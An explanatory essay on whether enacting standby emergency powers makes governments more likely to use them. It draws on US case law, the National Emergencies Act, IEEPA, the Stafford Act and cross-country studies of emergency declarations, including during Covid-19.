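# Does Creating Standby Emergency Powers Make Their Use More Likely?

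## What a standby power is and how its effect can be tested

An emergency power legally permits a government to do in a crisis what the law forbids at other times, such as taking over a factory, closing a border or holding people without trial. Many legislatures enact emergency powers years before any crisis. These are standby powers, which stay unused until a stated condition (the trigger) is met or an official declares that it is met. Activation is the official act that brings the power into use, such as a declaration, an order or a letter. Some standby powers are available only in a state of emergency, a formally declared period in which a government holds powers it normally lacks.

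Critics have long argued that a government with a standby power will find a reason to use it. Defenders answer that a government without one will still act in an emergency, but under fewer legal limits. The dispute matters to anyone drafting a new standby power, including the powers some people now propose for shutting down AI systems.

An ordinary power has no such waiting period. Police officers make arrests every day, and courts review those arrests often enough that people know roughly where the limits are. The Congressional Research Service guide *National Emergency Powers* separates the US president's powers into those that are always available and those that "remain dormant until the President formally declares a national emergency". Elizabeth Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that such a declaration makes available,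 on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026) reports that the declaration is the only condition in nearly 100 emergency provisions. Under those provisions, a president who wants to use a power also decides whether there is an emergency.

The drafters of a standby power have time to deliberate but must guess what the crisis will look like. When a law is drafted during a crisis, its drafters know what has happened, but they write in haste, and legislators often pass such laws without serious debate. Goitein gives the usual reason for legislating in advance, which is that existing law may not fit a sudden event and a legislature with two chambers may be too slow to change it. A crisis law that stays in force can also serve as a standby power in the next crisis. In the 1970s a US Senate committee found at least 470 significant emergency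 statutes without time limits. Legislators can keep crisis laws from lingering by including a sunset, a date on which a power, or an order made under it, ends unless someone renews it.

### Premature use, mission creep and substitution

Premature use means using a power before its trigger is met, or when ordinary law would have been enough. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the southern border, after Congress repeatedly refused to fund it. Goitein notes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low. Trump said of the declaration, "I didn't need to do this." The US statute gives the president wide discretion over what counts as an emergency, so a use can be premature without being plainly illegal.

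Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes it was not created for. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross gives the example of the Feed and Forage Act of 1861, a Civil War law for provisioning the army, which the US government used to fund the invasion of Cambodia more than a century later. Gross thinks the danger grows as a law ages and people forget the original crisis.

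Substitution happens when a government uses a different legal power because the most fitting one is missing, blocked or too strict. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which never mentions tariffs. Congress had passed other laws that do, but one caps a temporary surcharge at 15 per cent and 150 days, and others require investigations first. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. Some legislatures try to prevent substitution with an exclusivity clause, which makes one law the only lawful basis for a given measure.

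### The claim that emergency powers invite use

The best-known statement of the claim that creating standby emergency powers makes their use more likely comes from a case about a power Congress had never granted. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The order rested on no specific statute, according to the official summary of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman's lawyers relied instead on the president's general constitutional powers, and the Supreme Court ruled against them.

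Concurring in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson observed that the framers of the Constitution had given the president almost no express emergency powers. They knew that a crisis makes a good pretext for taking power, and he suspected that they also suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson was speculating about the framers' suspicions, and he was arguing against the "inherent" power that Truman's lawyers claimed, which had no text to limit it. He thought much better of standby powers, and praised the American practice of passing statutes that "lie dormant in normal times" because the public could read them and learn how far they went. The Attorney General had listed 99 such statutes in 1939.

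Later readers have left out Jackson's hedges. Chief Justice Roberts quoted the line as a flat statement in the tariff case, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, and applied it to a statute that grants dormant powers. Jackson's claim may hold for such statutes too, but showing that requires evidence he did not supply.

Jackson did offer a short comparison of three countries. Weimar Germany's constitution let the president suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement, and governments of every political persuasion invoked that power more than 250 times in 13 years. In France only parliament could grant the powers of a "state of siege". In Britain ministers held enormous powers through two world wars, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls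 them. This claim is narrower than the famous sentence and more useful, because it locates the danger in who controls activation rather than in the mere existence of the power.

A standby power could lead to more use in four ways. The simplest is that it makes action easier, because a government can sign a declaration instead of having to win a vote or negotiate. Gross describes this effect in Israel, where a 1948 ordinance allowed the government to issue emergency regulations. Ministers used it sparingly and mostly for security until the early 1970s, but after the 1973 war they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar whom Gross cites found that they often ordered strikers back to work when nothing was urgent or milder means would have worked, and wrote that having the orders available had a "narcotic effect" on officials.

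A standby power can make officials easier to blame for doing nothing. An official with no legal power can tell the public that the law doesn't let the government act. Once the power exists, that excuse is gone, and if the crisis turns out badly, people will ask why nobody used it. An official who acts needlessly may face less criticism, since nobody can prove that the disaster wouldn't have happened otherwise. This is an inference about incentives, not a finding, though it fits Jackson's description of the president as the focus of public hopes.

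A standby power may also come with staff, procedures and drafted orders, and people whose job is to prepare for its use will tend to suggest using it. Gross argues that bodies created to manage a crisis often outlast it, and that officials who have worked with fewer restraints rarely want the old ones back.

Finally, each use can serve as a precedent for the next. Goitein thinks the 2019 border declaration opened the way for President Biden's attempt in 2022 to cancel student debt under a different emergency law. The Supreme Court blocked that attempt. Gross describes a longer sequence, drawn from a study of Ireland. The legislature passes a law against terrorism, and the police stretch it within terrorism cases. After judges and the public accept this, the police apply it to ordinary crime, and the legislature eventually writes the practice into the ordinary criminal code.

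These routes should produce different patterns of use over time. If ease or blame drives use, it should rise from the first crisis after enactment. Routines and precedents take time to develop, so if they drive use, it should start slowly and grow later, as in Israel. Precedent can also have an effect without a standby power. Truman's lawyers defended the steel seizure by pointing to earlier seizures, chiefly President Roosevelt's takeover of an aircraft plant in 1941, and Jackson had to explain at length why that case was different.

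### The claim that governments act anyway

Gross starts from the premise that constitutional arguments have seldom stopped a government that believes the nation is in danger. His main American example is Abraham Lincoln in 1861. Between the attack on Fort Sumter on 12 April and the meeting of Congress on 4 July, Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, spent money that Congress had not appropriated, enlarged the army and navy beyond their legal limits and let the army's commander suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. On this view, the lack of a standby power changes the legal basis for a government's actions but may not much change the actions themselves.

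Gross largely opposes writing emergency laws in advance because, he argues, powers written into law spread into ordinary government and stay there. Under his alternative, the Extra-Legal Measures model, an official who thinks it necessary may break the law but must say so openly. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or punish it. John Locke had allowed rulers a similar "prerogative" to act against the law for the public good, but he assumed that the people consented in advance. Gross wants explicit consent afterward, because an official who cannot be sure of getting it will hesitate.

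This model is weakest on ratification, because it relies on officials hesitating when they are unsure their actions will be approved afterward. According to Gross, Congress in 1861 had no real choice but to approve actions already taken. If approval is close to automatic, officials face little of the uncertainty that should make them hesitate.

Governments sometimes improvise even when they have a lawful tool, which also weakens the simpler argument that they improvise because they lack one. Jackson counted three statutory routes that Truman could have taken and did not. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let Truman order the steelworkers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour. He therefore used the seizure as a substitute for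 a lawful power he already had. More recently, Goitein reports, President Trump threatened to keep control of the Washington police by declaring a national emergency, although none of the 137 provisions gives him authority over that force. Having lawful powers available may reduce improvisation, but it does not end it.

### Whether emergency powers only ever grow

Lawyers use the term "ratchet" for the theory that every crisis leaves the executive with more power than it had before. If the theory is right, each new crisis begins with a larger stock of standby powers. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets these powers grow but not shrink, and that the theory assumes the people who consent to such changes are implausibly short-sighted. Executive power has grown, but they think long-term changes in technology and population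 explain the growth better than a series of emergencies does. They add that individual rights may also have expanded, which the theory ignores.

Posner and Vermeule also deny that decisions made in emergencies are worse than others. *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), their reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, credits the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Great Depression with social security, and argues that a crisis can break up an unjust status quo. Vermeule (2008) makes the test easier to apply. He accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

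The objection about mechanisms is weaker than it looks, because Gross described several in the same year, namely habit, precedent and surviving institutions. He also gave an example from Israel. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called the emergency regulations inherited from British rule tyrannical and immoral. His own government later told parliament that the country could not give up special measures while it remained under siege, though the government did reform them. One case cannot establish a general rule, and Posner and Vermeule are right to ask for more than a list of examples. However, their argument mainly concerns how far judges should defer to the executive, and it does not settle whether having a statute already in place makes intervention more likely.

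### Why a count of uses proves little

Weimar's 250 suspensions of rights are alarming, but the republic also went through attempted coups, hyperinflation and a depression. We can't tell from the figure how often German governments would have suspended rights, lawfully or not, under a constitution without the emergency clause.

Recent American counts have a similar gap. Diamond finds that President Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any of his predecessors this century issued in four or eight years, excluding orders under the 1977 economic law. Earlier presidents had largely the same statutes and used them far less. The increase is good evidence that the person in office matters and that the statutes did little to restrain a president who wanted to use them, but it cannot show what he would have done without them. The count also misses several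 deployments of the National Guard, because it covers only orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies".

Counting the uses of a standby power can overstate its effect. Suppose that a government faces 100 crises. With a standby power, it intervenes 20 times, each time using that power. Without the power, facing the same crises, it would intervene 15 times, 9 by stretching an old law and 6 by passing a new one. The power therefore adds 5 interventions, so a count of its 20 uses overstates the effect fourfold. The chance of intervention in a given crisis rises from 15 to 20 per cent.

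The totals don't show whether the change is for the worse. If 4 of the 20 interventions under the power were unjustified, against 6 of the 15 without it because existing laws stretched to cover emergencies fit them badly, then the power led to more interventions but fewer unjustified ones. If instead 9 of the 20 were unjustified, against 3 of the 15, then the power added 6 unjustified interventions and removed one justified one, even though the totals are the same.

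| Invented example, 100 crises | With the power | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Unjustified, if old laws fit badly | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Unjustified, if the power invites abuse | 9 | 3 | +6 |

The example assumes a fixed number of crises, but Jackson suspected that emergency powers produce emergencies, so that a government with such a power will declare a crisis where another would see an ordinary problem. A researcher who counts declarations as crises will miss this effect, because every needless declaration adds both one crisis and one use. The list of crises has to come from another source, such as records of earthquakes, epidemics, wars or attacks. That list will leave out cases like the 2019 border declaration, which followed no sudden event, so they need to be counted separately.

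### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparisons across countries come closest to the invented example, because some constitutions contain emergency clauses and others do not. With enough countries and years, a researcher can test whether governments with stronger powers declare more emergencies after disasters of similar size. But countries choose their constitutions. A state with a history of coups may write a strong emergency clause because of that history, and the clause will then appear to cause emergency declarations that actually result from the history.

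Comparing one country before and after a change in its law removes many of those differences. But legislatures tend to rewrite emergency law just after a crisis, when much else is changing too, so the most informative legal changes are those made for unrelated reasons. For instance, when the US Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in general in 1983, Congress lost its power to end a national emergency without the president's signature. No emergency prompted that ruling, so a change in presidential behaviour afterwards would be easier to attribute to the law.

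A power that has long gone unused can disprove the claim that powers are always used soon after they are granted, but it is poor evidence that such powers are safe. Presidents had used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows the detention and deportation of people from hostile nations, in only three wars before President Trump invoked it in 2025, outside any declared war, against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. A power can go unused for decades because its limits work, because no suitable crisis occurs, or because successive leaders choose restraint, and only the first is evidence that the law was drafted well.

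Cases where no fitting power existed bear on the hardest figure to find, the 15 in the invented example. Lincoln's actions in 1861 are one such case, and the June 2026 order against two AI models, for which the US government turned to export controls, may be another. These cases can show that governments improvise and how they do it, but they are little help in estimating how often. A government that breaks or bends the law leaves court cases and histories, while one that looks for a power, finds none and gives up usually leaves no record.

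## What statistical studies of emergency declarations show

About nine in ten national constitutions contain an emergency clause, which sets out who may declare a state of emergency and what the government may do during one. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have produced much of the cross-country research on how governments use these clauses. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), they counted at least 137 countries that declared an emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014.

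### The index of emergency powers

Emergency clauses differ widely. In Kazakhstan the head of the executive can declare an emergency alone, while in Liberia both chambers of parliament have to approve the president's declaration. To compare such rules, the two economists built an Index of Emergency Powers, which Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, describes. Three of its six components measure how easily a government can declare an emergency:

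- who has the power to declare it;
- who else has to approve it;
- how many kinds of event the constitution accepts as grounds.

The other three measure what the executive gains during an emergency:

- the power to dissolve parliament;
- the power to suspend basic rights;
- the power to seize private property or censor the media.

Each component scores between 0 and 1, and a higher score favours the executive. Bjørnskov and Voigt average the first three into a "cost" score and the last three into a benefit score. A high "cost" score means that declaring an emergency is easy, so "ease score" is a clearer name.

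Across all countries, the average of the whole index rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. This rise looks like the ratchet that Posner and Vermeule doubted, but it could have happened without any change to existing constitutions, because many new states adopted constitutions in those decades.

The index covers only constitutional text, so the 137 statutory powers that a US president can activate by declaring a national emergency do not affect the American score.

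### When governments declare emergencies

In the 2018 study, countries without an emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with one, which seems to contradict the claim that emergency powers invite use. The abstract bases this finding on descriptive statistics, a plain comparison of the two groups, but Voigt later wrote that the difference holds with other things equal. The summary of *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024), a revised version of the study, repeats the other main findings but not this one.

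Even if the result is right, it compares constitutional standby powers with statutory ones, rather than governments that have standby powers with governments that lack them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) point out in *This time is different?* that countries without a constitutional clause usually declare emergencies under ordinary statutes. The group without clauses is also small, about a tenth of all countries, and may differ from the rest in other ways. A declaration under a flood-relief statute may do far less than one that suspends constitutional rights, but each counts once.

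Voigt suggests that a constitutional clause might restrain governments because politicians and citizens both tend to overreact after a shock, and rules they agreed on in calmer times can hold them back. This is a serious argument for legislating in advance, and it runs against the four routes by which a standby power could increase use. But the comparison of the two groups doesn't test it, because a constitution is also harder to amend than a statute, and that alone might explain the difference.

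The study's other main result is that, among countries with an emergency clause, governments that could declare an emergency more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil such as unrest or attempted coups. A plausible explanation is that a government that fears for its survival will declare an emergency however difficult the procedure is, while a government facing a flood can often choose between emergency powers and ordinary law. If so, how easy it is to declare an emergency matters most when the need for one is least clear. One exception to the disaster result is that large disasters were more likely to lead to a declaration where the legislature had more power.

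Reverse causation is a smaller worry here than in most of this research, because a constitution does not affect whether an earthquake happens. Drafters in countries with many earthquakes might still make emergencies easy to declare, but in data for 1990 to 2011 the two economists found almost no correlation between the share of people affected by disasters and either score.

Terrorism is harder to study because attackers respond to what governments do. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) examined 79 countries and found that more attacks made a declaration more likely, and that repression usually rose afterwards. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks. Bjørnskov and Voigt see this as a reason to doubt that emergencies work, but governments may keep emergencies in force where they rightly expect more violence.

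### Covid-19 as a common shock

The pandemic offered a cleaner comparison because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. Italy declared an emergency first, on 31 January 2020. By 10 May, 99 governments had done so, about half the world's total. Bjørnskov and Voigt confirmed the start of each emergency in at least two independent news sources. They estimated, for 158 countries, what made a government declare an emergency on a given day if it had not already done so.

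This time the benefit score predicted declarations and the ease score did not. Both scores come from constitutions written before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot have influenced them. The paper's conclusion is that governments behaved as "power-maximizers". The evidence fits that view, but it also fits governments declaring emergencies because they needed the powers to respond to the virus. A government that needs to requisition hotels or restrict movement has more reason to declare an emergency if doing so allows it to take those measures. The estimate for ease is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the benefits.

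The paper goes further in its conclusion and calls the severity of the epidemic "irrelevant", but its own estimates contradict this. The number of recorded infections strongly predicted declarations, and the coefficient implies that each doubling of infections roughly doubled the odds of a declaration on a given day. A rise of 0.1 in the benefit score had a similar effect. Governments seem to have responded both to the disease and to the powers a declaration would give them. Hospital capacity, which many of them cited as the reason for lockdowns, made no detectable difference.

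Governments could also intervene without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president declared no emergency but issued some 50 emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that both governments used decrees instead because past abuse had made states of emergency too unpopular. To see whether this was common, Bjørnskov and Voigt split countries at the median by the strength of the executive's decree powers and by benefit score. The table gives the proportion of governments in each group that declared an emergency.

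| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, low benefit score | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies, high benefit score | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies, low benefit score | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies, high benefit score | 57% | 20% |

Among democracies, the pattern supports substitution, since governments with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies. Autocracies fit less well, because where emergencies brought them few benefits, those with strong decree powers declared more. The benefit score made no difference among democracies with weak decree powers.

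The Argentine and Indian cases also show why the number of declarations is a poor measure of the number of interventions. In the invented example of 100 crises, a researcher who counted only formal declarations would miss the 15 interventions made without the power, and would estimate that the power caused 20 extra interventions instead of 5.

Other scholars interpreted the pandemic differently. David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele worried about "executive underreach", naming the presidents of Brazil and the United States as leaders who did too little. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argued that courts, legislatures and local governments had constrained executives more than critics acknowledged. Bjørnskov and Voigt accept that some governments did too little, but reply that those governments could have acted without declaring an emergency. They also note that in many countries the highest courts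 handled dozens of cases of executive overreach. They count these cases as evidence that governments kept trying to expand their powers, though the rulings also show that the limits sometimes worked.

### Unlawful emergencies

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) measures misuse more directly than studies of how often emergencies are declared. It compares 853 declarations with the constitutions that governed them and classes 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. A government can break the rules by declaring an emergency improperly, ignoring constitutional limits while it lasts or keeping it in force too long. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break these rules.

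Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Strict rules could be provoking governments into evading them. The pattern could also arise partly because each additional requirement is one more that a government can break. Where the constitution lets a president declare an emergency alone, doing so is lawful even if the reasons are weak.

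A count of unlawful emergencies will therefore miss premature ones like the 2019 border declaration. It will also include some sensible ones, since a government might respond well to a real epidemic and still break the law by missing a deadline for parliamentary approval.

The pandemic reversed one of these findings. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, report that unlawful emergencies during Covid-19 were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher under constitutions with more permissive emergency provisions, which supports the critics of broad standby powers. But it was higher in countries with a better rule of law too, which is odd if unlawful emergencies are just a sign of bad government. Independent courts and a free press may expose violations that go unrecorded elsewhere. Governments under tight legal limits also have more rules to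 break when they act in haste.

### Deaths and human rights

Supporters of emergency powers can accept some misuse if the powers save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise their earlier analysis of natural disasters, which found that countries with higher benefit scores had more deaths, not fewer. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the association. The analysis covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. It compared disasters that affected similar numbers of people and took account of national income, population, form of government and the previous year's deaths.

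The two economists report that human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. Their detailed estimates also link high benefit scores to worse abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, in severe disasters, so it is hard to tell which feature of a clause causes the harm.

A bigger problem is that the results were the same whether or not a government declared an emergency, even though a power to suspend rights should have no effect until someone activates it. The paper's explanation is that the content of the clause affects how governments behave even without a declaration. A simpler possibility is that badly governed states both write broad clauses and handle disasters badly. Countries that have recently had a coup tend to give their executives more discretion in an emergency, and a coup may well leave a state less able to run a rescue. The controls remove some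 of these differences but probably not all.

Evidence on press freedom during Covid-19 has a similar weakness. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded 132 government actions against journalists and the media, including arrests and new laws on "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such actions than those that had not. Among autocracies, 52 per cent of those with high benefit scores had arrested journalists, against 16 per cent of those with low scores. There was no clear difference among democracies. Abuse was again associated with the written powers but apparently not with declaring an emergency, so the clause may be a sign of a repressive government rather than a cause of its behaviour.

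Older research on repression is no more conclusive. Davenport (1996) found that governments with an emergency clause were less willing to repress their citizens. Keith and Poe (2004) found more human rights abuses where the clause constrained the executive more tightly.

### Emergencies and the decline of democracies

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion means a decline in a country's democratic attributes, which can fall well short of dictatorship. The 75 per cent is a relative increase, so if the risk of erosion were 4 per cent in a year without an emergency, it would be 7 per cent in a year with one.

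This finding is about the use of emergency powers. Lührmann and Rooney compared periods with and without an emergency, and a country may have the same powers on paper in both. If standby powers lead to more emergencies, and emergencies damage democracy, the 75 per cent figure helps to estimate the harm from each extra emergency. It does not measure how many extra emergencies the powers produce, if any.

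The emergencies also may not have caused the decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, and a war or a wave of protest may cause both the declaration and the decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), an earlier version of the paper, compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom that a democracy is already seriously ill. That version put the increase at 59 per cent, for the same number of democracies over the same years. The difference between the two versions' estimates suggests that the result depends a good deal on modelling choices.

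The cause of the emergency also seems to matter. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that democratic institutions declined after governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest. They found no effect after emergencies declared over terrorist attacks, and most aspects of democracy improved after those declared over natural disasters. By contrast, researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, found that repeated disasters made democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, especially in weaker states. They mainly blamed emergency measures that governments found hard to reverse. However, their figure measures the effect of the disasters, and a weak state that fails its citizens after a flood may lose their support with or without an emergency declaration.

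All these counts also depend on governments using the word "emergency". The Israel Democracy Institute compared five once-stable democracies that had declined and found that some of the damage came from extraordinary powers that worked like emergency powers but were not called that in law.

### Disaster declarations before and after the Stafford Act

Before-and-after comparisons within one country would avoid many of these difficulties. Data for them exist in *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019), which coded the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. The political scientist Andrew Reeves has made such a comparison for one American power.

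A US disaster declaration is separate from the national emergencies described earlier. It releases federal money and other help after a storm, flood or similar event, usually at a state governor's request. The president needs no approval from Congress and does not have to explain the decision. In November 1988 the Stafford Act increased the aid available to states and widened the president's discretion to grant it.

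Reeves (2011), in *Political Disaster*, examined about 900 disaster declarations across the 50 states from 1981 to 2004. He used insurance records to control for the number and cost of disasters in each state, and measured how close the state's last three presidential elections had been. If presidents declared disasters only according to need, the closeness of elections should make no difference.

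Reeves found no significant relationship between a state's electoral competitiveness and its number of disaster declarations before 1988, but a large one afterward. In the later period, a competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year, compared with 0.43 for an uncompetitive state with the same disaster damage. The average number of declarations also rose from 20.5 a year in 1981–88 to 46.9 in 1989–2004, although these totals are not adjusted for changes in the weather or in the amount of property at risk.

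Reeves acknowledges a problem with the timing. Every year in his "before" period falls under Ronald Reagan, who left office two months after the Stafford Act passed. Reagan won two landslides and may have had little reason to court close states, so the change of president could also explain the result.

The evidence for the earlier period is also limited. It covers only 400 of the 1,200 state-years, and Reeves's estimate of the effect of competitiveness in that period is −0.11, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.09, which includes his estimate of 0.04 for the later period. The data therefore show that competitiveness mattered after 1988, but they do not clearly show that it mattered more than before.

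Other explanations remain possible even for the later period. Reeves counted declarations, not governors' requests, so competitive states may have received more declarations because their governors asked more often. Insurance records also leave out damage to uninsured property. In 91 state-years, presidents declared at least one disaster although insurers recorded no catastrophe, most often in thinly populated states such as Alaska and Montana. Some of those declarations may have been premature, but one can't tell from the records which ones were and which followed real disasters with few insured losses. Reeves's main results did not change when he dropped these cases.

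Earlier researchers disagreed about how political these decisions are. Reeves cites Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel, who attributed half of disaster relief in the 1990s to politics, and Richard Sylves and Zoltán Búzás, who found that a state's partisanship had no significant effect on approvals from 1953 to 2003. But the pattern Reeves found continued after the period he studied. In *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, Kriner and Reeves found strong evidence that President Obama's disaster declarations favoured swing states.

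Presidents had been declaring disasters for decades before the Stafford Act, which both increased the aid they could provide and loosened the constraints on their power. The Act's effect therefore cannot show what would happen if Congress granted a power where none existed. More generous aid also gives governors a better reason to request it, which would increase declarations even if presidents applied the same standard as before.

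Reeves also found that presidents have an electoral motive to declare disasters. Each declaration in an election year added a little over one percentage point to the statewide vote for the president or the president's party, and presidents after Reagan declared more disasters in the fourth year of a term than in the first. In the terrorism study, by contrast, governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, which Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute to a belief that voters dislike emergencies. Disaster declarations bring voters money, while emergencies declared after terrorist attacks usually restrict what voters can do, so elections may encourage governments to use some standby powers and discourage them from using others.

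## United States: the National Emergencies Act and the economic emergency law

American presidents declare national emergencies far less often than they declare disasters, but a national emergency gives them many more powers. It can let a president freeze assets, redirect military funds or take over radio stations. The government publishes these declarations, so researchers can trace which powers presidents have used and which have gone unused for decades.

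### How a national emergency begins and ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out a procedure for using powers that Congress has written into other laws. It works in four steps:

1. The president declares a national emergency. The Act does not define the term, and nobody else has to agree.
2. The declaration makes powers in other statutes available, and the president names the ones the government will use.
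3. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.
4. The president can end it sooner, and Congress can end it by passing a law.

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president for signature. Diamond describes this as the Act's main check on the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive in this way, because a measure with the force of law has to go to the president, who may veto it. Congress now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

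The change moved the burden from the president to Congress. Under the original rule, 51 senators and 218 representatives could end an emergency if every member voted. Today 34 senators can keep one in force even if everyone else in Congress votes to end it.

In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end the border wall emergency, but President Trump vetoed their resolution. Under the 1976 rule, their vote would have ended the emergency. The vote was the only one of its kind in four decades, according to *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, updated September 2019) by the Brennan Center for Justice, which argues for tighter limits on these powers.

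The old rule applied for only about five years, too short a time to usefully compare how presidents behaved before and after *Chadha*. The timing of later abuses isn't clear evidence that the ruling caused them, either. Leaving aside the economic emergency law, Goitein finds little abuse of these powers before 2019, 36 years after the ruling. Losing the check made the wall emergency harder to stop, but it cannot explain why earlier presidents didn't try something similar.

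Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, argued that Congress has more power than the veto rule suggests, because either chamber can refuse to approve the annual spending that a president's policy needs. Congress has used spending laws to stop presidents from moving Guantánamo detainees to the United States and from aiding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the wall emergency fits his argument poorly, because Trump declared it to obtain money that Congress had refused.

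### Most standby powers have no recorded use

The Brennan Center's guide lists 136 powers that become available in a national emergency; Goitein later counted 137. To use 96 of them, the president only has to sign the declaration. Another 12 have token conditions, such as a certificate from an agency head whom the president can presumably instruct. Fifteen have more substantial restrictions, such as a requirement that the emergency involve the use of armed forces, and 13 require Congress to declare the emergency.

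The Brennan Center for Justice found no sign that anyone had ever used 67 per cent of these powers (about 91). Presidents and their officials had used six of the powers more than ten times each.

Presidents declared 62 national emergencies between the passage of the 1976 Act and September 2019. Each declaration let them use dozens of other powers with little extra effort, but they mostly didn't use them. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that creating emergency powers makes their use more likely.

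However, a large unused share offers limited reassurance, because most powers can remain unused even while presidents regularly turn to new ones. If each power had a 1 per cent chance of use in any given year, 67 per cent would still be unused after 40 years (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), which matches the Brennan Center's figure. Yet with 136 powers, presidents would use an average of 1.4 a year, and most of those uses would be the first for that power. This example is simplified, since the real chances vary widely from one power to another.

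Many of the powers on the list are too minor or outdated to tempt a president. One lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries, and another lets the Interior Secretary close the Fort McHenry National Monument. At least four are obsolete, including one about an island in the Panama Canal Zone that the United States no longer controls. By contrast, one law lets a president suspend the ban on testing chemical and biological agents on people without their knowledge. If presidents avoid using a power like that, the reason is more likely to be conscience or fear of scandal than careful drafting of the law.

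The researchers counted uses by searching a legal database for documents that cited each statute, so they would have missed any use that left no such document. Their list also leaves out secret presidential orders and laws that do not depend on a declared national emergency, such as those on insurrections.

Presidents also use these powers unevenly, so a drafter learns little from the two-thirds figure about whether a new power will stay unused, unless it resembles the unused ones. The economic emergency law, which presidents have used most, covers a wide range of transactions, requires no vote, and is aimed mainly at foreigners, who can't vote against the president who uses it.

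National emergencies often last for years. Those that had ended by September 2019 had lasted 9.6 years on average, and 34 of the 62 were still in force. Because the average leaves out those 34, it probably understates how long emergencies last. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Each emergency expires after one year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a signature, so some reformers want emergencies to expire unless Congress votes to keep them.

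A long emergency gives officials time to find new uses for it. In 2017 Trump used the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to deal with a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots. Presidents Obama and Trump both cited economic emergencies to reduce or cancel pay rises that federal workers were due by law. The Brennan Center accepts that there was arguably an economic crisis when Obama took office, but he kept citing it throughout his two terms. These small examples suggest that mission creep often begins with administrative convenience.

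### From sanctions to tariffs

The economic emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, has wartime origins. Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act to let the president "regulate" imports, both in war and in peacetime emergencies. In 1977 Congress left the wartime power in that Act and moved the peacetime power to the new one.

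The new Act sets more specific conditions for its use than the National Emergencies Act. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The government can then block, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions involving foreign property. The Brennan Center points out that the power can reach an American's assets, or a deal between two Americans, if a foreign national has an interest in the property.

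The president first declared an emergency under the law in 1979, to block the property of the Iranian government. Later orders also targeted people and groups other than governments. In 1995 President Clinton banned transactions with people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process, and a 2001 order blocked diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone. Presidents also used the law to keep export controls in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) describes the law as central to the modern US sanctions regime.

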